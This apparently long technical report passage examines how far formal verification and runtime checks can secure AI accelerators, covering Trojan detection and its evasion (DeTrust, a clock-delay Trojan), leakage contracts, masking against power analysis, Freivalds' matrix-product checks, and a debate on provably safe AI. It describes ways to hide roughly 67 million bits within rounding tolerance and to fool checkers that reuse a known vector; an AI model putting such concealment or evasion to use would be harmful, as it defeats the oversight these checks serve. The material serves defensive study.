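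If the solver proves that the outputs can never differ, the rules determine every output for every sequence of inputs. A design proven to follow them can't contain a Trojan that changes any of those outputs, however rare its trigger, which is a much stronger guarantee than passing any number of tests. Dai and Yavuz mention a related technique that compares two copies of the same RTL with different don't-care values to see whether an attacker could observe the difference.

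A complete specification can still be wrong, and it covers only the outputs it lists. If it omits a debug port, it does not restrict what that port outputs. A complete specification is also hard to write for a whole accelerator. It would have to fix both each result and the clock cycle in which that result appears, and designers deliberately leave much of that timing unspecified in caches and memory controllers.

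### Searching a design for suspicious logic

Without a complete specification, a reviewer can look for logic that seems to have no ordinary use. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) proposed a method for this called unused circuit identification, or UCI. It checks for pairs of signals that always have the same value during a design's normal tests. Suppose a switch passes on the correct result unless a trigger fires, in which case it passes on the attacker's value. If the trigger never fires during testing, the switch's output always equals the correct result. UCI flags the switch because a plain wire would have done the same job in those tests.

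A year later, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues showed in *Defeating UCI* how to build malicious circuits that the method doesn't flag. In these circuits, no suspicious pair of signals stays equal throughout the tests, but the circuit as a whole still behaves normally until the trigger arrives. Two of UCI's inventors co-wrote the paper.

FANCI, which Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan published in 2013, estimates how often changing one input of a piece of logic would change its output, and it doesn't depend on the tests. In a full adder, flipping input a always changes the sum and changes the carry in half of all cases. In a Trojan that waits for one 64-bit value, flipping an input bit changes the output only if the other 63 bits already match, which happens in one case in 2^63. FANCI flags inputs that so rarely affect the output.

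In 2014, Zhang, Yuan and Xu responded with *DeTrust*, which spreads a trigger over several clock cycles. A 64-bit trigger could check sixteen groups of four bits in the first cycle and store the sixteen results in registers. It could combine those results in groups of four in the second cycle, then combine the remaining four in the third. Every gate then has only four inputs, and each input affects the output in one case in eight, which is quite ordinary. FANCI examines only the logic between one set of registers and the next, so none of these gates looks suspicious. A tool could examine several cycles together, but the amount of logic to analyse grows quickly with the number of cycles.

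UCI and FANCI are still worth running because they take little effort to run and catch careless attackers. But a Trojan doesn't have to contain the unused logic that UCI looks for, or the inputs with little effect on the output that FANCI looks for, so an attacker who knows either rule can design around it. An attacker can't do this at the outputs a complete specification covers, because any forbidden change there makes the proof fail.

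### Arithmetic that outsiders had to work out

For the most important operation in an accelerator, buyers don't even have an incomplete list of rules. NVIDIA GPUs multiply matrices in units called tensor cores, which add up several products at once. The final digits of the result depend on how many products a core adds together, how many digits it keeps and how it rounds. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, quote NVIDIA's documentation for the instruction: "The accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified." (Subnormal numbers are those too small for a format's normal range.)

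Valpey and colleagues wrote formulas for the ways a tensor core might work. They asked a solver for inputs on which two of the formulas would give different answers, and ran those inputs on real GPUs. For example, the exact sum of 2 and −2⁻⁴⁰ is slightly less than 2, so rounding towards zero, which an earlier study had reported, would give 2 − 2⁻²³. The older GPUs they tested returned exactly 2, because they drop the digits of the small number before adding it.

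The solver took just over a minute to show that a sum of five terms needs three extra bits for carries, but after six hours it had found no answer for the nine-term sum in the next generation.

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, extended this work to eleven GPUs, up to NVIDIA's B200. The table gives their findings for 16-bit inputs and 32-bit results, and what their models imply for two sums whose exact answer is 1 + 2⁻²³.

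| GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept | 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ | 1 + four terms of 2⁻²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²³ |

The result can even depend on which factors the program multiplies to get the same product, and on which instruction it uses. On the V100, adding two terms of 2⁻²³ to 1.5 × 1.5 gives 2.25 + 2⁻²², but adding them to 1 × 2.25 gives 2.25. On the H100, one instruction for 8-bit numbers uses a unit that keeps 13 binary places, while another converts the numbers to 16 bits and uses the more precise unit.

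*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) found that AMD's MI100 adds each small group of 16-bit products exactly and rounds only at the end. An earlier study had concluded that it kept just three extra bits. AMD's next generation ignores subnormal 16-bit inputs, which the MI100 handles.

Independent work and testing can support a specification inferred in this way, but they can't rule out rare exceptions. *Hawkeye* (2026) independently reconstructed the arithmetic of the A100's generation and also found that it drops low digits before adding groups of products. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their models with real GPUs on up to 10 million random inputs, but one 16-term sum of 8-bit numbers has about 10^77 possible inputs. They learned of one odd rule for extremely small numbers only after a user reported a mismatch between their model and a GPU, and a Trojan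 with a 64-bit trigger would be far harder to find by chance.

A specification inferred from a chip also can't show that the chip is correct, because it describes whatever that chip does. An inspector who repeats a calculation on a second chip can still use it to show that the two behave differently. Without a model of both chips, the inspector can't distinguish tampering from ordinary rounding. NVIDIA and AMD could make inference unnecessary by publishing the rules their chips follow.

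### Can proof secure a physical machine?

Some researchers want proof to do much more than check arithmetic. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that humanity can safely control artificial general intelligence only by building systems that provably meet human requirements. They distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to believe that it is. Their argument has roughly five premises:

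1. People can model physical, digital and social systems precisely in formal terms.
2. People can state what the systems must never do.
3. Engineers can design the systems so that proofs are feasible.
4. AI will make the proofs cheap to find.
5. The systems that people build will match the models.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue for most of these openly. The fifth is needed to get from a theorem to a machine.

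Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects mainly to the first premise. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. At best, a proof gives a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world over a short time. In his example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor in the computer failed. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

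He adds that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the data a model would need. In 2022, a leading simulation of one simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating trillions of cells for years. He also doubts that AI advances will overcome these obstacles in time.

One reader called the article uncharitable because some of the proposals are much narrower than this. A DNA synthesizer that provably won't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require a model of the human body, and neither does AI hardware that works only in a permitted place.

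In the discussion of Dickson's article, Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has models based on those laws. He also argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones with verification in mind. His aims included chips that don't leak signals to hostile sensors, and he said that provably secure hardware would allow firm limits on the computing power available to an AI.

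Other readers questioned his second premise. One accepted that a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but argued that proving a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server would require describing every way the rest of the world could go wrong.

The exchange about physics is the most relevant to chips. One reader argued that scientists rarely derive everyday behaviour from basic laws, and instead use experiments to choose a separate approximation for each purpose. The reader added that engineers build in large margins to suppress whatever the approximations miss. Another reader replied that scientists generally know what each approximation leaves out and can do a more exact calculation when needed.

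Both descriptions fit an accelerator. The digital model of a gate works because designers allow enough margin for voltage and time, and within that margin it is extremely good. Dickson's point about complexity therefore has less force here than it does for viruses, since people designed the chip to follow a simple model. But memory also has a simple digital model, and Rowhammer's activation pattern takes it outside the margin. Knowing the laws of physics also would not have shown Bird and Layzell which effect their failed simulation had left out.

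Applying exact physics to a particular chip would require knowing the doping and shape of its transistors, and imaging just one layer of a large die takes weeks at best.

### The VIPER dispute

People argued publicly about the fifth premise long before anyone applied it to AI. In the 1980s, Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory, designed a simple microprocessor called VIPER for uses in which a failure could kill people. Its designers intended from the start to verify it formally, and its promoters described the design as proven correct.

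Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, did much of the proof with the theorem prover HOL. The designers had described VIPER at several levels. The top level stated what each instruction should do, the second divided the work into major steps, and the third showed blocks such as registers and the arithmetic unit, with gates and silicon below. Cohn proved that the second level matched the first, but completed only part of the proof for the third.

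*The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) explains why even a finished proof would not have covered the physical chip. A proof can only relate one formal description to another. It can't show that a written specification captures what the designers intended, because their intentions are in their heads. It also can't show that the chip matches its formal description, because a chip is a physical object that people can observe and measure but can't derive from axioms.

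In 1991, Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims made about the proof. The company went into liquidation before the case was decided, so no court ruled on what "proven correct" means for a chip.

Intel's specification and RTL shared outdated behaviour that the designers did not want, which illustrates the gap between intentions and specification. Testing exposed it because the testers compared the chip with something other than the specification used in the proof. Becker and colleagues' doping Trojan falls in the gap at the other end, between the lowest model and the silicon.

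### What cheaper proofs would change

Omohundro wrote in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. AI has since improved enough at mathematics that the premise about the effort needed to find proofs no longer looks like the weakest of the five.

If proofs took less effort, chip designers could extend work like Intel's to memory controllers and other blocks that they now mostly simulate, and could repeat every proof after each change. A theorem prover might also succeed where a solver runs out of time, by using arguments like the induction above, which covers adders of any width.

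Suppliers could deliver a proof with each block of RTL. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a buyer could run a small, trusted checker without trusting the supplier or the AI that wrote the proof. This would help against a Trojan in purchased RTL, which Warnecke and colleagues thought could be found only by reverse-engineering. The approach would work only if the buyer chose the specification and checked that it was complete. Otherwise, a malicious supplier could prove something true and harmless about a block that also contains a Trojan.

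Deciding what to prove would remain difficult. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes taking a neural network that had learned to add, extracting an ordinary program from it and proving that the program adds any numbers correctly. It is much less clear what an accelerator's management processor should be allowed to do than what addition is, and an AI that drafts the rules could misunderstand them or leave some out. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider this a substitute for other work on AI safety.

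Making proofs easier to produce also wouldn't make it easier to inspect silicon. Even if AI could quickly verify an entire accelerator's netlist, a factory could still change the doping during fabrication.

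## What a specification and a proof establish about leakage

Intel's proofs covered whether results were correct, but not whether the circuits leaked information. Engineers can also prove secrecy properties, but these need a different kind of specification, because a single run of a circuit doesn't show whether it leaks.

A multiplier can be designed to finish after one clock cycle if either number is zero and after three cycles otherwise. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of shortcut as a common optimisation. Multiplying 5 by a secret weight of 0 gives the correct answer after one cycle. The leak is visible only when this run is compared with another, such as one where the weight is 7 and the answer takes three cycles.

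### Noninterference

Noninterference is the property that changing the secrets never changes what an observer can see. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, defines it over pairs of starting states. Let σ and σ′ be two states that differ only in their secrets, and let O(σ) be everything the observer sees during the run that starts from σ. Noninterference requires that, for every such pair,

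O(σ) = O(σ′)

Suppose the multiplier's input a is public, its weight w is secret, and the observer sees only a "done" signal, which is 1 in the cycle when the result appears.

| a | w | "Done" in cycles 1, 2, 3 with the shortcut | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 7 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The first two rows differ only in the secret, but the observer sees different signals, so the multiplier with the shortcut violates noninterference. One such pair is enough to disprove the property. Without the shortcut, a counter controls the "done" signal, and neither number affects the counter, so noninterference holds for every a and w.

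The property doesn't measure how much a circuit leaks. A shortcut that reveals whether an 8-bit weight is zero leaks only about 0.04 bits per weight on average if all 256 values are equally likely, but a full bit per weight if half the weights in the network are zero.

An observer who can also see the product learns something about w from any working multiplier. Deutschmann and colleagues therefore separate a circuit's data signals, such as operands and results, from its control signals, such as "start" and "done". They call a circuit data-oblivious if its control outputs depend only on its control inputs.

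### Following a secret through the gates

Information flow tracking looks for leaks by giving every signal a label that records whether a secret could affect it. For an AND gate with inputs x and y and labels Lx and Ly, the output's label is

(Lx AND Ly) OR (Lx AND y) OR (Ly AND x)

An AND gate with a secret input x and a public input y outputs 0 when y is 0, whatever x is, and the label stays clear. When y is 1, the output equals x and the gate sets the label. In the multiplier with the shortcut, the circuit that tests whether w is zero passes its label to "done" whenever a is not zero.

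The labels are conservative, so they can mark a signal as secret even when it reveals nothing. If w is secret, simple tracking marks the output of w XOR w as secret, although that output is always 0. According to *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues, 2018), gate-level tracking is suited to selected modules, such as an encryption block or a bus controller, but it becomes too complex for larger systems and can miss rare cases when run in simulation.

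### Comparing two copies of a processor

Fadiheh and colleagues' own method, unique program execution checking (UPEC), replaces labels with a setup like the miter used in equivalence checking. The two circuits are identical, though, and their memories differ only in one protected secret. Both copies start in the same internal state and run the same program, and a solver searches for any program that makes their states differ. A difference proves a leak if it appears in a register visible to software. In an internal register it is only a warning, because the secret may never get any further.

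UPEC was applied to RocketChip, an open-source RISC-V processor that executes instructions in order. If the secret was only in main memory, the solver took 35 minutes to prove that it couldn't spread. If the cache also held a copy, the solver ran for three hours and the secret reached 23 internal registers. Showing that it went no further took ten person-days. The proofs assume that the cache works correctly and that the operating system doesn't leak the secret itself.

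Fadiheh and colleagues also changed 17 of the design's roughly 250,000 lines to remove a delay in the cache. The faster processor passed all its functional tests, but it was now vulnerable to an attack they call Orc:

1. The attacker's program writes to one line of the cache, chosen as a guess.
2. It tries to read the secret, which the processor will refuse.
3. Before the refusal takes effect, the next instruction uses the secret as an address and requests data from the cache.

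If the secret points to the guessed line, the request has to wait for the write to finish, so the program takes slightly longer. Revealing one byte takes at most 256 guesses. UPEC produced its first warning in one minute and proof of the leak in three.

The check also found an ordinary bug in the original design. Privileged software could move the start of a locked memory region without a restart, which the specification forbids. RocketChip's developers have since fixed it.

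Deutschmann and colleagues extended UPEC to data-dependent timing and reduced the proof to a single clock cycle. They show that if two copies of the design agree on their control state in one cycle, they will still agree in the next, and induction extends this to the rest of the run. This let them analyse BOOM, an out-of-order processor with a ten-stage pipeline. They also found a timing flaw in Ibex, a smaller processor that other engineers had already verified extensively.

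### Leakage contracts

No processor can prevent every program from leaking secrets. A program that waits one second when a secret bit is 0 and 100 seconds when it is 1 will leak that bit through its running time on any reasonable hardware. A leakage contract therefore lists what the hardware may reveal about each instruction and leaves the programmer to ensure that this information doesn't depend on secrets.

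Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, define what it means for hardware to satisfy a contract. Let C(p, σ) be the list of things the contract allows program p to reveal when it starts from state σ, and let H(p, σ) be what the attacker actually observes. For every program and every pair of starting states,

if C(p, σ) = C(p, σ′), then H(p, σ) = H(p, σ′)

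The programmer proves that changing the secrets doesn't change C. The hardware designer proves the line above. Together, the proofs show that changing the secrets doesn't change H, which is noninterference for that program on that hardware.

The multiplier with the shortcut satisfies a contract that allows it to reveal whether either operand is zero. That may suit an encryption program whose author can keep secrets out of multiplications, but not a neural network with secret weights, because the program has to multiply by them and some may be zero. For the neural network, the designer would need to remove the shortcut or provide a way to switch it off.

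#### Which processors have been checked

*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) gives the first proofs that the RTL of real processors satisfies such contracts. Its tool, LeaVe, builds two copies of a processor and searches for facts that stay true in both. The proofs assume an attacker who sees the clock cycle in which each instruction finishes. Every contract in the table also reveals which instructions the program executes.

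| Processor | What else it may reveal | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, 2 stages | Nothing | 7 minutes |
| DarkRISCV, 3 stages | Nothing | 11 minutes |
| Sodor, 2 stages | Outcomes of branches | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default version | Outcomes of branches, whether a divisor is zero, whether memory accesses are aligned | 25 hours |
| Ibex with a small cache | Outcomes of branches, whether a divisor is zero, memory addresses | 23 hours |
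| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | Everything the default version reveals, plus the numbers being multiplied | 22 hours |

The tool exposed some leaks that a programmer could easily overlook. On Sodor, a branch can take a different number of cycles depending on its condition even if both outcomes lead to the same next instruction. On Ibex, division takes one cycle if the divisor is zero and 37 otherwise.

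The proofs assume that the processor computes correctly, that debug mode is off, and that no interrupts occur. These are sensible simplifications for a first proof, but an attacker with physical access might use the debug port. The method also applies only to processors that finish at most one instruction per cycle.

Guarnieri and colleagues also studied speculation, in which a processor predicts the outcome of a branch and starts work before the outcome is computed. The processor discards the results of a wrong prediction, but the cache may still reveal which addresses it used. They proved, using mathematical models, that several proposed defences stop an untrusted program from reading secrets outside its own memory. The same defences don't fully protect encryption code that is already working on a secret.

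#### Contracts for chips whose design is private

Writing a contract by hand is laborious. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes a way to generate one from RTL and prove that it covers every leak that can appear in the model. A buyer without the RTL can't use this method.

*Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and Marinaro, 2026) instead infers contracts by testing x86 and ARM processors from the outside. The contracts account for every leak that appeared during testing, but the tests could miss a rare exception, as could the tests that researchers used to infer arithmetic rules for tensor cores.

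Manufacturers could publish leakage contracts themselves. Intel and ARM already promise that, if software turns on a special mode, certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. According to Reineke, these promises don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and nobody has yet expressed the promises precisely as leakage contracts.

A proof about clock cycles also doesn't show how long each cycle lasts. A chip that slows its clock when it draws too much power may take longer on some data than on other data, even if the number of cycles is always the same.

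### Hiding secrets from a power measurement

An attacker who measures power can learn from signals that never affect timing. The usual defence with a mathematical proof is masking, which splits each secret into random shares. To mask a secret bit s, the circuit picks a random bit m and stores

s₀ = m and s₁ = s XOR m

Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever s is. The two together give s, because s₀ XOR s₁ = s.

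Suppose each share that equals 1 adds one unit to the power. If s is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, so the power is 0 or 2 units and averages 1. If s is 1, exactly one share is 1, so the power is always 1 unit. Because the averages are equal, the attacker has to look at the spread. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ units, the number of traces needed grows roughly as σ² without masking and as σ⁴ with two shares. At σ = 10, the attacker needs on the order of a hundred traces without masking and ten thousand with two shares.

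#### Computing on shares

Ishai, Sahai and Wagner (2003) gave masking a formal foundation in *Private Circuits*. In their probing model, the attacker can read the exact values on any t wires in the circuit. The circuit is secure if those values have the same probabilities for every secret. This is a form of noninterference that compares probabilities instead of single observations.

XOR is easy to compute on shares, because the circuit can process each share separately. An AND of two secrets a and b is harder because it mixes their shares:

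a AND b = a₀b₀ XOR a₀b₁ XOR a₁b₀ XOR a₁b₁

The order of the steps matters. If the circuit first computes a₁b₀ XOR a₁b₁, the result equals a₁ AND b. That wire is always 0 when b is 0, but is 1 half the time when b is 1, so reading it tells the attacker something about b. The repair is to add a fresh random bit r before combining the mixed terms:

c₀ = a₀b₀ XOR r

c₁ = ((r XOR a₀b₁) XOR a₁b₀) XOR a₁b₁

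Combining c₀ and c₁ cancels the random bit and gives a AND b. No single wire depends on either secret. Protecting against more probes takes more shares and more random bits, and in Ishai, Sahai and Wagner's construction the circuit size grows with t², where t is the number of probes.

#### Power contracts

Masked software can still leak if two shares of a secret bit s interact inside the processor. If a register holds the share s₀ and the program overwrites it with the other share, s₁, the register bit flips exactly when s is 1. Power consumption then depends directly on s, even though the program never computes s.

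Programmers need to know which values may jointly affect a processor's power consumption. *Power Contracts* (Bloem, Gigerl and colleagues, 2022) provides this information in a contract and verifies the Ibex core against it. Wang and colleagues explain that the method requires an engineer to specify where each hardware register's value appears in the contract's simpler model. This would be difficult for caches and branch predictors, whose contents can depend on many earlier instructions.

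### When neighbouring wires combine the shares

Masking proofs normally assume that each share contributes to the power consumption independently of the others. Capacitance between neighbouring wires can break this assumption.

Suppose that two wires start at 0 volts and then take the values s₀ and s₁. Each wire has a capacitance Cg to its fixed surroundings, and there is a capacitance Cc between them. With a supply voltage of V, the energy drawn is:

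| s₀, s₁ | Secret s | Energy drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2Cg·V² |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (Cg + Cc)·V² |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (Cg + Cc)·V² |

As with crosstalk delays, Cc has no effect when both wires rise together. The average is therefore Cg·V² for s = 0 and (Cg + Cc)·V² for s = 1. These differ by Cc·V², so the average reveals the secret, which masking was supposed to prevent. The netlist contains no gate that combines the shares, so a proof about the netlist would still succeed.

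De Cnudde, Bilgin and colleagues (2017) looked for this effect in *Does Coupling Affect the Security of Masked Implementations?* They put a masked encryption circuit on an FPGA, varied the placement of the parts that handled different shares, and tested the power measurements for leakage. Placing those parts close together changed the leakage they detected. In *Hardware Masking, Revisited* (2018), De Cnudde, Ender and Moradi attributed such leaks to the failure of the assumption that the shares' contributions to power consumption add up.

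A detectable leak of this kind doesn't always help an attacker. Let the coupling shift the average by ε, measured in units of one share's normal signal. Exploiting the shift takes roughly (σ/ε)² traces, while the attack on the spread takes roughly σ⁴. Coupling gives the easier attack only if

ε > 1/σ

Coupling has to exceed 10% of the normal signal to matter when the noise is σ = 10, but only 0.1% when σ = 1,000. Coupling could therefore be a greater concern on large, noisy chips, where a designer might expect masking to work best.

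Levi, Bellizia and Standaert (2019) also pointed out, in *Reducing a Masked Implementation's Effective Security Order with Setup Manipulations*, that the leaks from coupling in earlier experiments had usually been weaker than those that remain in any masked circuit, so they hadn't made attacks easier. But by changing the supply voltage and the resistor used to measure the current, they amplified the leaks enough to improve real attacks on an FPGA and an ARM processor. They considered coupling the likely explanation but did not claim to have proved it. The owner of an accelerator could make similar adjustments.

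#### Stronger models and layout rules

In response, Faust, Grosso and colleagues (2018) proposed the robust probing model, in which a probe on one wire can also reveal neighbouring wires, or values that pass briefly through a gate before its output settles. If a secret is split into two shares and adjacent wires carry them, one probe can reveal both shares and therefore the secret. The designer can prevent this by adding a third share or keeping the wires apart.

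To apply this model, the designer has to know which wires are neighbours, so the final check has to come after routing. Separating the shares in the layout reduces the capacitance between them, but the circuits that process them still draw current through the same power grid. Processing the shares at different times helps with this but is slower. The proof holds only if the factory follows the layout and the designer has listed every coupling strong enough to matter.

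### A Trojan made from delays

A factory could make a chip leak secrets despite its masking proof, without adding a gate or moving a share. Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, using a masked version of PRESENT, a small encryption algorithm. The masked version was provably secure against attacks that use average power consumption.

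The circuit adds terms to its shares to keep them properly random. The terms cancel when the shares are combined, so they don't affect the answer. Ghandali and colleagues slowed the paths that carry these terms. At the normal clock speed, the terms still arrive in time and the masking works. At a particular higher speed, the registers store the shares before the terms arrive. The answers remain correct, but the shares are no longer random enough, and an attacker can recover the key from the circuit's power consumption.

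The team manufactured the circuit in two chip technologies and showed that triggering the Trojan made the chips vulnerable. The attacker needs to control the clock. On a custom chip, slight changes inside the transistors are enough to slow the paths without changing the netlist, so the proof about the netlist stays valid.

A device with this Trojan would pass a leakage test run only at its normal clock speed. To find the Trojan, a tester could measure path delays or repeat the test at many clock speeds.

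### What has been proved for accelerators

There appears to be no published leakage contract or information-flow proof for a commercial GPU or TPU as of October 2026. Deutschmann and colleagues' case studies are all open-source designs, including several "hardware accelerators", a term that covers any circuit dedicated to one task. The published contract proofs are for small CPUs. Reineke reports that the methods don't yet scale to complex commercial processors, whose designs outside researchers usually can't see. Intel engineers have searched for leaks in an execution unit, so a manufacturer could at least start by checking selected blocks.

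Parts of an accelerator may be easier to verify than a CPU. A matrix array that follows a fixed schedule has control signals that don't depend on its data, and a proof about one multiply-accumulate unit applies to every identical copy in the RTL. The designer would still have to prove that the connections between the units preserve the property. Caches and memory controllers would be harder to verify, because thousands of threads share them and one thread's delay depends on what the others are doing.

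A useful contract might allow an accelerator to reveal the program, the size of each layer and the memory addresses it uses, but never the weights or the user's data. A mixture-of-experts language model would break this contract, because each token passes through only a few parts of the network, selected based on the text. The addresses of the weights therefore depend on what the user wrote. Even on hardware that satisfied the contract, the software would have to hide which parts are used, for example by loading every part for every token, which would lose much of the speed that the mixture-of-experts design is meant to provide.

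Protecting the same calculations from power measurements would cost more. If only the weight is secret, a designer can split it as w = w₀ + w₁, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number of bits, and compute

a·w + c = (a·w₀ + c) + a·w₁

This takes two multiplications instead of one. In later layers the input a may also be secret, and splitting both numbers takes four multiplications. The clamp is harder to split because it depends on the size of the whole sum, which can't be determined from either share alone. The circuit would need many masked AND gates and new random bits for each clamp, and its designer would have to check the layout for coupling between the shares.

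## Relying on a chip that cannot be fully verified

An owner who can't rule out a Trojan in an accelerator can still limit the harm it does. Wrong results are much easier to guard against than leaks, because someone with trusted hardware can check the results from outside the machine. A leak may not affect the results, as with the second Trojan that Becker and colleagues designed, so protecting a secret requires controlling everything that could carry it out of the machine.

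### Checking a matrix product

Most of an accelerator's work is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes far less computation than producing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, showed how to do this check in the 1970s. Suppose the accelerator receives two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. A trusted checker then checks C in four steps.

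1. After C has arrived, pick a random vector x of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by x, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Bx).
3. Multiply C by x.
4. Accept C if the two results are equal.

A correct product always passes. To see how the check catches an incorrect one, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With x = (1, 0), A(Bx) and Cx are both (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. With x = (0, 1), A(Bx) is (22, 50) and Cx is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. Two of the four possible vectors of 0s and 1s expose the error.

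The same argument works for any size. Let D = C − AB, and suppose D has a nonzero entry in column j. Fix every entry of x except the jth. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes Dx, so at most one of the two choices can make Dx zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, and k independent vectors reduce this bound to 2⁻ᵏ. For twenty vectors, the bound is about one in a million.

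Multiplying two matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n² per vector. For n = 8,192, this is

3n² / n³ = 3/8,192 ≈ 1/2,700

of the work. If the accelerator multiplies whole numbers and adds them up exactly, one vector can be enough. The checker does its arithmetic modulo a large prime q and picks the entries of x from 0 to q − 1. The chance of missing an error is then at most 1/q, as *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021) explains. With q = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is less than one in 10¹⁸.

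The check takes longer than its operation count suggests, because a GPU multiplies large square matrices efficiently but spends most of its time fetching data when one matrix is narrow. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) timed the check with ten vectors on an NVIDIA H100, using 32-bit floating-point numbers. At n = 1,024, it took nearly twice as long as the multiplication it was checking. At n = 8,192, it took 2.5% as long as the multiplication, although it needed only about 0.4% as many operations. At n = 32,768, it took 0.48% as long.

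Veit ran the check on the same GPU as the multiplication, which is fine for catching accidental faults. To catch a Trojan, the check has to run on a separate device that the owner trusts, and that device has to read all three matrices, about 400 megabytes for a single product at n = 8,192 with 16-bit numbers. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system in which a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, checks the products that an untrusted GPU returns. The owner then has to trust the maker of that processor.

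Freivalds' check would help against some of the attacks that defeat other methods. One is Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan, which changes a model's parameters only inside the accelerator. A checker that holds the original parameters computes Bx from those, so the accelerator's answer no longer matches. This works however rare the trigger is, and even if the Trojan is previously unknown, but the checker has to examine the product that the Trojan corrupts. An owner who checks 1% of products at random has a 1% chance of catching an attack that corrupts a single product.

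### What rounding does to the check

Floating-point hardware rounds its results, so even a correct C gives slightly different values for A(Bx) and Cx. The checker has to accept small differences, so an attacker can introduce an error small enough to pass the check.

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, measured these differences on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Their residual is the largest entry of A(Bx) − Cx divided by the largest entry of Cx. For correct products, it was about 2 × 10⁻⁴ with FP16, a 16-bit format, and between 1.5 × 10⁻³ and 1.8 × 10⁻³ with BF16, another 16-bit format with a wider range but less precision. They set the tolerance at three times the largest residual they saw from a correct product.

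In one demonstration, a flipped bit in an FP16 product raised the residual to 2.0 × 10⁻³. The checker rejected the product because the residual exceeded the tolerance of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴. The same rule would give a tolerance of about 5 × 10⁻³ for BF16, so an error with the same residual would pass.

The chance of missing an error now depends on its size. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) replaces the zeros and ones in x with random numbers from a normal distribution. If one row of D contains errors whose squares add up to σ², the corresponding entry of Dx is a normal random number with standard deviation σ. With a tolerance of ε on that entry, and σ well above ε, one vector misses the error with probability of about

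0.8 · ε/σ

An error with σ ten times the tolerance passes a check with one vector about 8% of the time and a check with eight vectors about twice in a billion tries. If σ is half the tolerance, the error passes all eight about 69% of the time. Veit saw a similar cut-off in tests that changed a single entry of C. On chips from Apple, AMD and NVIDIA, the check caught none of the changes that were half its threshold or smaller and all of those at least 1.5 times the threshold.

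Errors that small usually harm a neural network no more than ordinary rounding does, but they could still carry a message. If an attacker can choose one low-order bit in each entry of an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix product without exceeding the tolerance, the product can hold about 67 million hidden bits. The message gets out only if those numbers leave the machine, and most intermediate results never do.

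#### Keeping the vector unpredictable

The check fails completely if the chip knows x in advance. Suppose two entries of x are both 1. In any row of C, the chip can add 5 to the entry in one of the two matching columns and subtract 5 from the entry in the other, and Cx doesn't change. Alpay and Başaran used this weakness to get a result accepted even though its error was half as large as the correct output. A coordinated version of the attack fooled four checkers at once because they all used the same previously published vector.

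Their remedy is to calculate x from a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the claimed output C. Changing C then changes x unpredictably, and anybody can repeat the check later. But an attacker can now calculate x too, and try one wrong C after another until one passes. If each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of passing, this takes a few hundred attempts on average. A checker that picks x secretly after receiving C avoids this problem and needs fewer vectors.

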